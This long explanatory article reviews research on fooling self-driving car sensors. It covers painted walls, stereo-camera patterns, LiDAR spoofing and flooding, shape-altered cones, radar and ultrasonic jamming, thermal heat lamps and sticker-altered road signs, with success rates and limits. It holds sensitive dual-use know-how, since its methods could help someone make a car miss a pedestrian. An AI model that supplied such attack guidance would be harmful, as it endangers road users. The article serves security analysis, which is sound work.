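A flat picture can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car crashed through it, Futurism reported. A Lexus prototype with LiDAR detected the wall and stopped, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*.

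Rober's method drew immediate criticism. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) objected that he had accelerated by hand to about 40 mph, engaged Autopilot at the last moment, and disclosed neither the software version nor the type of computer in the car. Rober then published raw footage. TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road* reports suspicions that the editing favoured LiDAR or that the video was undisclosed advertising. Brad Ideas (2025) argued that Rober had tested the wrong product, because nobody should expect basic driver assistance to handle a painted wall. ZME Science replied that Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on the same cameras, which left its performance in doubt.

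A Tesla owner soon repeated the test with FSD. Version 12 failed to stop for the wall, which suggests that late engagement was not the whole explanation for Rober's crash. Version 13 did stop, so a car can detect such a wall without LiDAR. Each demonstration involved only a few runs at one wall, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

The camera recorded the wall correctly in every run. The error was in estimating depth, which a single image does not contain. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) includes 26 scenes built around illusions of this kind, such as flat patterns that look like holes in a wall. The illusions easily fooled software that estimates depth from a single image.

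A moving car has more information, because objects grow in the camera's picture as the car approaches them. Suppose the wall is 30 metres ahead and has a tree painted on it that appears to be 150 metres away. After the car has driven 10 metres, the painted tree looks 1.5 times as large, whereas a real tree 150 metres away would look only 1.07 times as large. Software that tracks this growth can therefore detect the wall, if it was designed or trained to look for the difference.

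### Two correct images and a wrong distance

Another way to recover depth is to use two cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. The distance is

distance = focal length × separation of the cameras / disparity

with the focal length and the disparity both in pixels. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 20 centimetres apart. A disparity of 20 pixels then puts an object 10 metres away.

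To measure the disparity, software has to find the same point in both images. On a surface with a repeating pattern, such as stripes, it may match a stripe in the left image with a neighbouring stripe in the right because the stripes look alike. If that makes the disparity 10 pixels instead of 20, the object appears to be 20 metres away instead of 10. If it makes the disparity 30, the object appears to be 6.7 metres away. The same 10-pixel error therefore changes the apparent distance much more when it reduces the disparity than when it increases it.

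Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the distance that stereo cameras measure to a real obstacle. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms and three neural networks, and found a similar weakness in the networks.

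In one driving test described in University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that half a second of the attack could trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. They reproduced the attack at up to 40 km/h, but only in a simulator. Existing defences did not stop it, and the researchers propose a new one that looks for ambiguous matches.

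Earlier attacks on stereo vision needed more preparation or stronger light than the 2026 patterns, which required no machine learning to design. *DoubleStar* (2021) used bright beams and the lens reflections they cause, which the software matched across the two images and interpreted as a nearby obstacle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object with a computed camouflage texture that made its estimated depth blend into the background.

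Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that these depth errors "can also happen naturally", for example with the regular bars of a fence. Engineers would call the fence a common cause, because it puts the same ambiguity into both images at once. The measured distance can then be wrong even when both cameras are working correctly. A second camera of the same kind therefore lets the car measure depth but does not provide an independent check on that measurement.

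Adding LiDAR does not necessarily solve this. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also attacked a system that fuses stereo images with LiDAR measurements, and the University of Florida reports the same underlying weakness in all the models tested. The attack used only a visible pattern and did not interfere with the LiDAR.

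## Attacks that survive a comparison of camera and LiDAR

Comparing LiDAR data with camera images stops many simple attacks. A laser can put false points in the road ahead, but no vehicle appears in the camera image, so the software has reason to reject the points. Hallyburton and colleagues measured how much protection this gives by repeating the 2020 attack by Sun and colleagues. They copied up to 200 points from partly hidden cars and digitally added them to KITTI scans, without taking the camera images into account.

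Detectors that used only LiDAR data often reported a ghost vehicle close in front of the car. Of the four fusion algorithms in this test, Frustum PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD generally reported one less than 5% of the time, and some did so less than 1% of the time. EPNet was the exception, but it was poor at filtering out false objects even without an attack. Nearly 40% of the objects it reported in unaltered KITTI scenes did not exist.

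The three resistant algorithms had no special defence against spoofing. Frustum PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet are cascaded designs, so false points have no effect where the camera's detector has found nothing. Hallyburton and colleagues call an attack naive if it ignores the second sensor, and their results are good evidence that fusion stops most naive attacks. They then designed an attack that accounts for the camera.

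### False points behind a real car

A camera's detection of a car is consistent with any distance within the frustum, the region of space visible through the car's box in the image. In the frustum attack, a laser puts false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real car, some metres in front of it or behind it. The camera and the LiDAR then both indicate a vehicle in the same direction. The LiDAR's distance is wrong, but the camera has no distance measurement to contradict it.

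Suppose a real car is 25 metres away, and the false points make the LiDAR's detector report a car of the same size at 32 metres. In the image, the false car's box is 25/32, or 78%, as wide and as high as the real one's. If the smaller box lies inside the larger, their overlap is 61% of the total area they cover. A rule that requires a 50% overlap would match them, although the two positions are seven metres apart. If the real car were 60 metres away, the same seven-metre error would leave an overlap of 80%. This may help explain why the attack generally worked better on distant cars.

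In one simulated case with these distances, 20 false points seven metres behind a car deceived Frustum PointNet. The car's own 238 points were still in the scan, but Frustum PointNet allows only one 3D object for each camera detection, so it reported the car at the false position and nothing at the true one.

The attacker has to know roughly where the real car is, but needs no access to the camera and no knowledge of the software. A loose, random cluster of points worked about as well as points in the outline of a car.

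### Eight algorithms and 75 million cases

Hallyburton and colleagues tried the frustum attack on eight perception algorithms, and all were vulnerable. Three of them, PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR, used only LiDAR. The other five were Apollo and the four fusion algorithms from the naive test. The researchers tested Apollo separately in a driving simulator and the other seven in more than 75 million simulated cases.

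These cases came from a much smaller number of scenes. For each car that an algorithm could normally detect in KITTI's validation recordings, the researchers varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and moved them from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. They called a car attackable if at least one combination worked. At distances of 15 to 40 metres, a ghost could be made to appear near the false points for nearly every car with every algorithm. At 35 metres, every algorithm except EPNet could also be made to miss about half of the real cars.

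The near-100% figure shows how widespread the weakness is, but it overstates an attacker's chance of success on a given attempt. An attacker beside a road may not know which combination works best against a particular car, and using one combination for every car cannot succeed more often than using the best one for each. Hallyburton and colleagues also acknowledge that KITTI is a small dataset and may not represent everyday driving.

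Hallyburton and colleagues concluded that LIFE, an existing consistency check by Jinshan Liu and Jerry Park, would not catch the attack. LIFE compares the camera's detections with the LiDAR's, but it first projects the LiDAR data into the flat image. That step removes distance, which is the only difference between the two sensors' detections. Hallyburton and colleagues relied on analysis and did not run LIFE, but its designers had already conceded that it could not detect most false objects placed behind or very near real ones.

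### From false points to a wrong decision

A ghost object has to last for several scans to affect a car's driving, so the researchers also tested the attack on a tracker, which links detections over time. They wrote the tracker themselves, using a standard method that predicts where an object should appear next and rejects detections too far from the prediction.

In the first test, a stationary car stood 35 metres away across an intersection. Over two seconds, the researchers added ten sets of false points that seemed to accelerate towards the self-driving car. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In the second test, the self-driving car was following another vehicle at 25 metres per second. Five sets of false points, each farther away than the last, made the vehicle ahead appear to accelerate away within one second. Adaptive cruise control would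 speed up, although the real gap had not changed.

This tracker was supposed to reject sudden, implausible jumps, but the false positions changed gradually enough to pass. Comparing successive scans therefore may not correct an error that fusion has missed.

The Apollo test used LGSVL, a driving simulator that models the sensors and the car's physics. The researchers could not alter sensor data while the simulator was running, so they recorded a normal drive, added false points to the recording and ran Apollo on the result. They then replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. Apollo reported an object between itself and the car ahead, and made an emergency stop in the middle of its lane.

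The researchers had also planned to put false points behind the car ahead, but they gave up because Apollo could hardly take evasive action even when a simulated car drove straight at it. Apollo's emergency stop therefore supports the claim about needless braking, but only the tracker's results support the claim that the attack could cause a car to close in on the vehicle ahead.

For the hardware check, the researchers aimed a laser at a VLP-16 LiDAR from behind a real car. They could place a cluster of false points at different distances along the line of sight and move it smoothly from scan to scan. They repeated this with the real car moving. The LiDAR and the laser stayed still throughout, so the check shows that existing equipment can produce the required points, but not that an attacker could keep the laser aimed at a passing car.

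Throughout these tests, the camera was not under attack and correctly recorded a car in that direction. The results therefore contradict recoverability, the assumption that one correct sensor is enough. They are consistent with the assumption of independent faults, because the LiDAR's error did not make a camera error any more likely.

The experiments tested only eight algorithms, and a better one might have located the car correctly. The image contains clues to the car's distance, and in the Frustum PointNet example the scan still contained the car's real points. But a better algorithm protects a self-driving car only if the car runs it, and the five fusion algorithms tested included examples of all three ways to combine a camera with a LiDAR.

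### Adding another view

The simplest remedy would be a second measurement of distance. Miroslav Pajic, who ran the laboratory where Hallyburton worked, suggests two sources for it in the Duke University announcement *Objects in Driverless Car Sensors may be Closer Than They Appear* (Hallyburton, 2022): a pair of cameras with overlapping views, and data from nearby cars.

With two cameras 20 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the disparity between the images is 8 pixels for a car at 25 metres and 6.25 pixels for one at 32 metres. That difference of 1.75 pixels should be easy to measure. At 60 and 67 metres, however, the disparities differ by only about a third of a pixel. The check becomes less reliable with distance, and the frustum attack still worked on most of the algorithms at 60 metres.

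Hallyburton calls stereo cameras a more reliable check but says "no software has been sufficiently validated" to decide whether they agree with the LiDAR, or what a car should do when they don't. Covering every direction would take several pairs of cameras. Work in 2026 also showed that an attacker can make stereo cameras measure the wrong distance by projecting patterns. Still, an attacker who targeted both the cameras and the LiDAR would have to make the two false distances match, which is harder than deceiving the LiDAR alone.

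Whether the extra cameras are worth their cost depends on who might attack. Pajic sees little risk that anyone would set up lasers to trick individual cars on a motorway, but thinks the risk is much higher for military vehicles.

Data from another car helps because it comes from a different position. A false point on one car's line of sight to a target is unlikely to also be on the line of sight of a car in the next lane. Pajic argues that a physical attack could not easily affect many cars at once, and that a cyberattack might not work on several brands. But this check requires another suitably equipped car nearby, and the receiving car has to rely on the data it is sent. Khan and colleagues include fabricated shared data among the attacks on car perception.

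### One printed object for two sensors

The frustum attack misleads only the LiDAR. In 2021 Cao and colleagues tried to use a single object to mislead the camera and the LiDAR at once. Stickers can change how an object looks to a camera, but they hardly affect laser echoes. An object's shape affects both sensors, because it determines where the laser pulses reflect and changes the object's outline and shading in the image.

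Cao and colleagues used a computer to search for small changes to the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, that would make both the camera and LiDAR detectors miss the object. The changes averaged a few centimetres and left the cone looking slightly worn. The 105 people they surveyed generally considered the altered cone no more suspicious than a normal one.

The search required full knowledge of the car's perception software, including both neural networks. Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker could get this knowledge by reverse engineering a bought or rented car, or could choose a car that runs open-source software. Once the object is printed, the attacker doesn't have to aim or time anything. In the frustum attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the software but must keep a laser on the sensor.

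The researchers carried out four main experiments.

| Experiment | Sensors | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, bench and toy car added digitally to 100 KITTI scenes each | Camera and LiDAR | The system detected it in every scene | Both detectors missed it in 91–100% of scenes |
| Full-size printed cube on a real road | LiDAR only | The detector found it in 84 of 99 scans | The detector missed it in 107 of 108 scans |
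| Miniature printed cone on a paper road | Camera and LiDAR | The two systems tested detected it at 19 and 16 of 20 positions | Both detectors missed it at 18 and 17 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving towards a cone in a simulator | Simulated camera and LiDAR | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

In the KITTI scenes, the objects stood 7 metres ahead, about the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. Cao and colleagues paired each of two LiDAR detectors with each of two camera detectors, giving four systems. They counted an attack as successful only when both detectors missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their finished detections could have recovered it. The cone and the bench succeeded in all 100 scenes against every system they were tested on, and the toy car, which was large enough for a child to sit in, succeeded in 91 to 97.

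When the researchers deformed the cone at random by a similar amount, both detectors missed it in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone does not explain these results. A toy car designed to deceive one of the four systems also deceived the others about 75% of the time on average, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know the exact software. However, some of the systems shared a detector, so the rate may be lower for a completely unfamiliar system.

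The result of 107 out of 108 comes from early in the project, when the researchers still had access to a car with a LiDAR. They drove it around a 75-centimetre cube and tested the scans on an older version of Apollo's LiDAR detector. The test used no camera. Neighbouring scans of the same cube were similar, so they do not amount to 108 separate trials.

After losing access to the car, the researchers tested a cone at roughly one-seventh scale in the laboratory, using a real LiDAR and a phone camera. They then enlarged the point cloud mathematically. At full size, the 20 cone positions they tested would all fall within a 40-centimetre square about 3 metres from the sensors. The success rates of 85–90% show that a printed object can mislead both real sensors at once, but they are weak evidence of what would happen when a car approaches a cone from far away.

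In the simulator, Apollo drove along a single-lane road at 30 km/h. According to its logs, neither detector found the altered cone in any frame, and Apollo hit it without slowing down. Apollo stopped for the normal cone every time. No experiment combined a full-size object, both real sensors and a moving car.

The miniature cone is a counterexample to the assumption that the camera and LiDAR are not attacked simultaneously. It does not contradict recoverability, because the attack left neither sensor correct.

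The laser pulses reflected from a real cone and the camera recorded its image, so both sensors measured correctly and only the detectors failed. A network that combined the raw measurements before detecting anything might have found the cone, but Cao and colleagues did not test that kind of fusion. Of the several defences they tried on the existing detectors, smoothing the input data worked best, but the attack still succeeded 66% of the time.

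An attacker could also deceive the camera and LiDAR with two separate but coordinated signals instead of one object. Khan and Hasan (2026) propose this attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, but they tested it only on recorded data that they had altered.

### Assigning the results to the assumptions

The attacks on fusion contradict different assumptions, depending on which sensors they left correct.

| Attack | Sensors misled | Sensors still correct | Assumption contradicted |
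|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost vehicle made with a laser, tested on a LiDAR alone | LiDAR | No second sensor in the test | None |
| Deletion of a real object's LiDAR points | LiDAR | Camera | Recoverability |
| Person projected in front of a Tesla | Camera | Radar | Recoverability |
| False points in line with a real car | LiDAR | Camera | Recoverability |
| Printed cone with an altered shape | Camera and LiDAR | None | No simultaneous attack |

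These results don't contradict the assumption that cameras and LiDAR fail independently in ordinary driving, because they measure what happens when an attacker has chosen the conditions. Testing that assumption would require counting how often the two sensors fail separately and together when nobody is interfering with them.

The closest thing to such a count is the comparison with randomly deformed cones. The camera and LiDAR detectors both missed these cones in 8% of scenes, and a car might meet a battered cone without any attacker. If the detectors had erred independently and equally often, each would have missed the cones about 28% of the time, since 0.28 × 0.28 is about 0.08. A lower rate for each would suggest a shared weakness. Cao and colleagues report only the joint rate, so their results don't show whether the detectors share one.

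### Radar and ultrasonic sensors

Adding a third kind of sensor might restore the assumption that the sensors are not all attacked at once. Radar is the obvious candidate because it measures an object's distance and relative speed with radio waves, so a laser aimed at a LiDAR would not affect it.

In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu tested the radar on a Tesla Model S for *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*. They parked the car two to three metres from a cart of equipment, which the dashboard displayed as a vehicle. When they transmitted radio interference, the displayed vehicle disappeared, and it came back when they stopped. This happened every time, with Autopilot on or off. They had much less success making the radar report a false distance. The displayed vehicle sometimes moved back and forth, but they could not time their signals precisely enough to control it.

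Yan and colleagues also tested ultrasonic sensors, which time the echoes of high-pitched sound and detect obstacles within about two metres. Ultrasonic noise stopped cars from Audi, Volkswagen, Ford and Tesla from warning about an obstacle. With the noise source close by, a Tesla that was parking itself drove into obstacles.

The researchers attribute this to some sensors raising their detection threshold when the surroundings are loud, so that the real echo falls below it and the sensor misses the object. Other models treated the same noise as an echo and reported an obstacle almost touching the sensor. This error makes the car stop unnecessarily, which is usually safer when parking than missing an object.

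These experiments show that radar and ultrasonic sensors are each vulnerable on their own. The radar tests used a stationary car at short range, and nobody attacked the radar, the ultrasonic sensors and the camera together. Yan and colleagues note that each type of sensor requires different attack equipment. Adding a third type therefore makes an attack that sends a separate signal to each sensor more expensive and harder to coordinate, but not impossible.

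An attacker who uses a single object does not need separate equipment for each sensor. Cao and colleagues expected radar to make their attack harder but warned that an object's shape also affects radar echoes. According to Khan and colleagues, Zhu and others demonstrated in 2024 that objects that interfere with LiDAR, camera and radar at the same time can get past redundancy checks. Adding radar to a camera and a LiDAR therefore does not, in general, restore the assumption that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once.

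Radar can still help against an attack on one sensor, but less than you might expect from having three sensors. In the frustum example, suppose the radar puts the other car at 24.5 to 25.5 metres and the attacked LiDAR puts it at 31.9 to 32.1. A single camera's reading is consistent with any distance up to about 100 metres, so it fits both. If Marzullo's method allows for one wrong sensor, it returns a range from 24.5 to 32.1 metres. Only two of the three sensors give a useful measurement of distance, so there is no majority.

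The self-driving car could act on the nearer measurement. That would be safe if the false points were behind the real car, but if they were in front of it, the self-driving car would brake unnecessarily, as Apollo did in the simulator.

Fusion software also has to use the radar's data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar fusion algorithms in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They altered the camera data in nuScenes recordings in eight ways, such as blurring the image, and the radar data in three ways, disturbing only one sensor at a time. Moderate camera disturbances severely reduced the algorithms' ability to detect objects and estimate distances, even though the radar data was intact. Disturbing the radar did much less harm.

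Zhou and colleagues say the difference arises because the algorithms rely heavily on the camera's detailed image. Radar supplies only a few points, which the software filters and often gives less weight. Attacking the radar therefore does little damage, but a working radar can also do little to correct the camera. Recoverability failed again in these systems, whose second sensor measures distance directly. The attacks were digital changes to recordings and the algorithms were research programs, so the results do not show how a commercial car would respond.

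### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that people, animals and objects give off. They work in complete darkness and can help in fog, and several self-driving companies have added them to their vehicles. They might be a good check on an ordinary camera, since a picture of a pedestrian on a billboard would not give off a pedestrian's heat.

In *The Heat is On*, presented in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues showed that a heat lamp can mislead thermal cameras in three ways. A very hot object can make the camera compress the rest of the scene into a narrow range of brightness, so a pedestrian fades into the background. Heat present while the camera recalibrates can leave a false shape that appears after the source is gone. Reflections inside the lens can also produce a false shape that keeps the outline of the heat source, so it can resemble a person.

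The researchers then tested two programs that combine thermal images with ordinary ones. They added the heat effects digitally to recorded thermal images and left the ordinary images unchanged. Without an attack, both programs scored an average precision of at least 94 out of 100 in detecting pedestrians. Under the strongest heating, the score fell by 80 points for a version of Faster R-CNN that merges the two images at the start, and by 31 points for DAMSDet, which extracts features from each image before combining them.

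False shapes also worked against the combined systems. Reflections that appeared only in the thermal image made DAMSDet report a nonexistent pedestrian up to 98% of the time, and Faster R-CNN up to 91%. Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain that DAMSDet prioritizes thermal features because it assumes the ordinary image will be poor in bad light. This is sensible at night, when a pedestrian may be visible only to the thermal camera, but it lets a fault in the thermal image override a clear ordinary image. These results therefore also contradict recoverability.

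The road tests used only thermal cameras. With the cameras on a car travelling at 40 km/h, all three detectors missed a pedestrian next to the heat lamp in every image from one camera and in 43% to 78% of images from another, which processes contrast differently. The detectors did not control the car.

Some of these errors can occur without an attacker. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that direct sunlight can disturb the camera's calibration much as a lamp does. Sunlight also causes glare in ordinary cameras and adds background light that a LiDAR's receiver has to reject. A low sun could therefore cause errors in all three sensors, even though each detects a different kind of signal.

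## How far the laboratory results apply to cars on the road

Most of the experiments described so far took place indoors, in a simulator or on recorded data. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 15 included real-world testing, and fewer covered varied weather or lighting. They attribute this partly to cost, since a road test requires a closed track, a safety driver and a car full of instruments.

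An attack that works in the laboratory is a danger on the road only if the target car has a sensor like the one tested, and the attacker can control the false signal as precisely as the researchers assumed and keep it on a moving car. The driving software must also act on the error, and somebody must want to carry out the attack.

### One model of LiDAR

Nearly all the laser experiments before 2024 used the VLP-16, which dates from 2016. Sato and colleagues tested whether the results applied to other sensors, using three first-generation LiDARs and six newer ones. They studied the effect on software using five detectors of three main types, including versions of PointPillars trained on five different datasets.

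Researchers with better equipment made the VLP-16 LiDAR report more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in the 2020 study by Sun and colleagues. They could arrange the points in the shape of a car or a person. The typical error was about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape moved by about 35 centimetres between scans. Earlier papers had assumed this kind of control without measuring it. Hallyburton and colleagues had assumed larger errors, so their simulated attacker was weaker than a real one could be against a VLP-16.

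With 6,000 points, an attacker can imitate a nearby car completely and no longer needs a detector that mistakes sparse points for one.

However, the 2024 measurements also showed that few LiDARs allow this. Sato and colleagues measured false points on seven models and could choose the shape only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c, from the same manufacturer and generation, fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The five newer models either vary their firing times or mark their pulses.

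The ghost-vehicle attacks of 2019 and 2020 therefore depended on a capability found on only one of the seven. The frustum attack, which puts false points in line with a real car, needs less control because a loose cluster of points is enough. But the attacker still has to choose the cluster's distance, and varied firing times make that harder too.

### Varied firing times and marked pulses

Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers.

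If a LiDAR fires at irregular intervals, an attacker cannot time a pulse to put a false point at a chosen distance. False points still appear, but the variation in timing scatters them. The scatter was a metre or two on the RoboSense Helios and tens of metres on some other models.

A LiDAR that marks its pulses can check whether an echo is its own. The Hesai XT32 sends pulses in pairs, and Sato and colleagues think it accepts an echo only if the gap between the two pulses is right. They inferred this from measurements because they found no official documentation. Pulses from another source can still match by chance. In the team's tests, 113 false points appeared in an XT32 scan, compared with 6,523 in a VLP-16 scan.

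To simulate how these features would affect detectors, they then placed a false car up to 14 metres ahead and moved its points by the errors they had measured. With fixed firing times, five detectors trained on KITTI reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With varied firing times, the average for each detector fell to between 16% and 34%. The protection depended heavily on the training data, as the PointPillars results show.

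| Training data for PointPillars | False car reported, fixed firing times | False car reported, varied firing times (average) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so scattering the points hardly protected them. Sato and colleagues recommend making the variation as large as possible, but their results do not support this for every detector. The KITTI version reported the false car in 2% of cases with the Helios's small variation and in 60% with the largest variation they measured. They counted any reported object that overlapped the intended position, so the 60% may include some objects that widely scattered points produced by accident.

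In these simulations, marked pulses lowered the success rate of ghost attacks by only 3% on average. Most detectors still report a false car if about 100 of its points get through.

A more complicated code would be harder to match by luck, but eye-safety rules limit the total light a LiDAR may send. If it uses N pulses for each measurement instead of one, each pulse can have only 1/N of the power. An echo's power falls with the square of the distance, so

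range with N pulses ≈ range with one pulse / √N

Four pulses per measurement would reduce a range of 200 metres to about 100.

### Hiding an object without predicting the sensor

The 2023 attack that deleted an object's points also relied on predicting when the LiDAR would fire, so it does not work on the newer models. Sato and colleagues found a cruder removal attack that works on them. It floods the LiDAR with rapid pulses, so that a false pulse is likely to arrive during each measurement. The object's points then scatter to random distances or disappear. The attacker cannot choose where the points go, but only has to destroy the object's shape.

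In an outdoor test, this attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector in all 100 scans over ten seconds. It also removed about 80% of the points in the affected area on the Livox Horizon, which varies its firing times. The Ouster OS1-32 lost only 28 points, but the researchers had no suitable laser for its unusual wavelength, so the result does not show that it could resist a better-equipped attacker.

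The researchers estimated the effect on driving with a simulator in which Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. They began the attack at different distances and ran each case ten times.

| Simulated LiDAR | Protective feature | Collisions, attack from 10 m | Collisions, attack from 15 m | Collisions, attack from 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
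| VLP-32c | None | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Helios | Varied firing times | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| XT32 | Marked pulses | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Varying the firing times reduced the number of objects that detectors missed in single scans by 35% on average compared with the VLP-16, but did not prevent collisions. With the XT32, which marks its pulses, detectors still missed the car in up to 32% of cases, but Apollo never hit it. The researchers think the tracker kept following the car between detections.

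Training data also involved a trade-off, as the versions of PointPillars that resisted false cars tended to lose real ones easily.

### A laser aimed at a car driving at 60 km/h

The 2024 tests used stationary sensors, and earlier outdoor attempts on moving cars had reached at most 5 km/h. In 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reported sustaining laser spoofing against a moving target on a straight, flat private road. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, from June 2026, still describes this as hard, because the attacker has to aim precisely and keep the laser on the sensor continuously.

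A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attacking equipment stood by the road near the pedestrian, tracked the LiDAR automatically and began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds up to 60 km/h, then applied detectors to the resulting point clouds.

Researchers tested the flooding attack on the Livox Horizon. On the Hesai AT128, which marks its pulses, they tested a new version that uses some knowledge of how the LiDAR scans. The table compares normal detection rates with the attacks' success rates at 60 km/h.

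| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack succeeded | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

In the Horizon tests, the detector always found the pedestrian at 20 to 40 metres without the attack, and almost never did with it. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds. Sato and colleagues take 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so a car at that speed that first detected a pedestrian in its lane 20 metres ahead would have no margin left.

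The AT128 results are much weaker at close range. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time even without an attack. If the researchers counted every missed pedestrian as a successful attack, the attack made almost no difference at that range. They attribute the lower success rate to their equipment, which often failed to pick up the LiDAR's light.

In a stationary test, however, the new version hid a real car from an XT32 with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. A year earlier, the XT32 had prevented every simulated collision. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* states that neither varied firing times nor marked pulses are enough to prevent a LiDAR from missing pedestrians. The evidence is good for varied firing times, but for marked pulses it comes mainly from stationary tests and from pedestrians more than 30 metres away.

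The researchers also created a false wall in front of a car driving at 60 km/h. The wall averaged about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. The LiDAR was a VLP-32c, whose firing times are predictable. The researchers counted points but did not test whether a car would brake.

### What happened when software was driving

Sato and colleagues tested a complete driving system on a small experimental vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR. Autoware controlled the vehicle on a private road at night. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. When the attack hid the inflatable car, the vehicle drove into it. In another test, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and did not move while the attack continued.

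These tests were run at 5 km/h for the hidden car and 15 km/h for the wall. The researchers chose the lower speed to avoid damaging the facilities, and the road was too short for anything faster than 15 km/h. Keio University's *Discovery of a Method to Disable Autonomous Driving Sensors* (2025) reports the 60 km/h result and the collision risk with Autoware in the same paragraph, but they come from different experiments. No test combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and software in control of the car.

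In these tests, Autoware's detector grouped nearby LiDAR points into obstacles without a neural network. Sato and colleagues discuss cameras and radar as possible protection but did not test them. They note that their equipment tracks only one LiDAR, and that a company such as Waymo may have its own countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that make highly automated cars with LiDAR. According to the 2025 announcement and Keio University (2024), LiDAR manufacturers also received the findings of both studies in advance.

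No published experiment has attacked the LiDAR of a working Waymo robotaxi. The 2024 study could not include Waymo's LiDARs because they are not for sale. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports Waymo's view that driverless cars need more than cameras. That view is about what the sensors can do in driving and does not establish how they would respond to an attack.

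### Road signs and commercial cars

Researchers can buy or rent ordinary cars, so there is better evidence about their camera systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently deceive one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested several cars to find out whether such results were typical (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024).

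Researchers obtained four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four, or which car gave which result. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to stop software from recognising stop signs or 25 mph signs. They then drove each car past the altered signs at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in bright afternoon light.

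The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks built for one detector were tried on another. Success against research software is therefore a poor guide to success against a commercial car, though one popular car had a serious weakness.

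Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the cars store signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Such a car needs to detect a false sign only once to be fooled, but an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it.

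Suppose there are n such moments and an attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of hiding a sign at all n moments is pⁿ, while the chance that the car detects a false sign at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 50% and n is 5, these chances are about 3% and 97%. In practice the difference would be smaller, because an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next.

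But memory cannot fully explain the results, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the only car the researchers deceived did remember them. The researchers describe memory as one possible major factor and could not check this in the cars' software.

The commercial tests covered only hidden signs. With the false signs and phantoms described earlier, the car's memory would help the attacker, because a sign that appears for a second could affect the car long after it has gone. A low success rate for stickers is therefore no reason to expect a low rate for projected signs.

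### Rain

Rain weakens a LiDAR's echoes. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, use a simple model of the loss in the air. For a rainfall of R millimetres an hour and an object z metres away, the fraction of the echo's power that remains is

exp(−0.02 × R^0.6 × z)

At 20 metres, a LiDAR's returning pulse keeps about 35% of its power in light rain (5 millimetres an hour) and about 5% in heavy rain (30 millimetres an hour). An attacker's pulse loses less over the same distance because it passes through the rain only once.

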